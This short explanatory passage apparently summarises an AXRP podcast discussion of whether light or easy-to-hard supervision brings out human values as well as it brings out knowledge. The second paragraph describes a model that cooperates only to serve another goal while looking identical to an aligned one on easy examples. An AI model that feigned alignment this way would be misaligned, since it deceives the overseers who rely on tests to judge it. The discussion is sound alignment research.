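Light supervision may also work less well for values than for knowledge. Hase explained on AXRP that some kinds of information are more useful than others during pre-training. Knowing about the world helps a model in many settings, but it is less clear that pre-training requires a model to adopt human values and act on them reliably. If it does not, a few easy examples of good behaviour may bring out much less than a few easy science questions do. Hase presented this only as a possibility. It fits the weak results of Burns and colleagues on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, although they used noisy labels instead of easy, correct examples.

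Filan described how a model that shares human values and one that cooperates only to serve another goal could behave identically on every easy example, so training on those examples would not favour either. Hase suggested giving models incomplete supervision about values and then testing them in situations where researchers take the time to work out whether the behaviour was harmful. People must be able to judge the behaviour in these tests, so good results would not show how the model behaves in situations people cannot judge.
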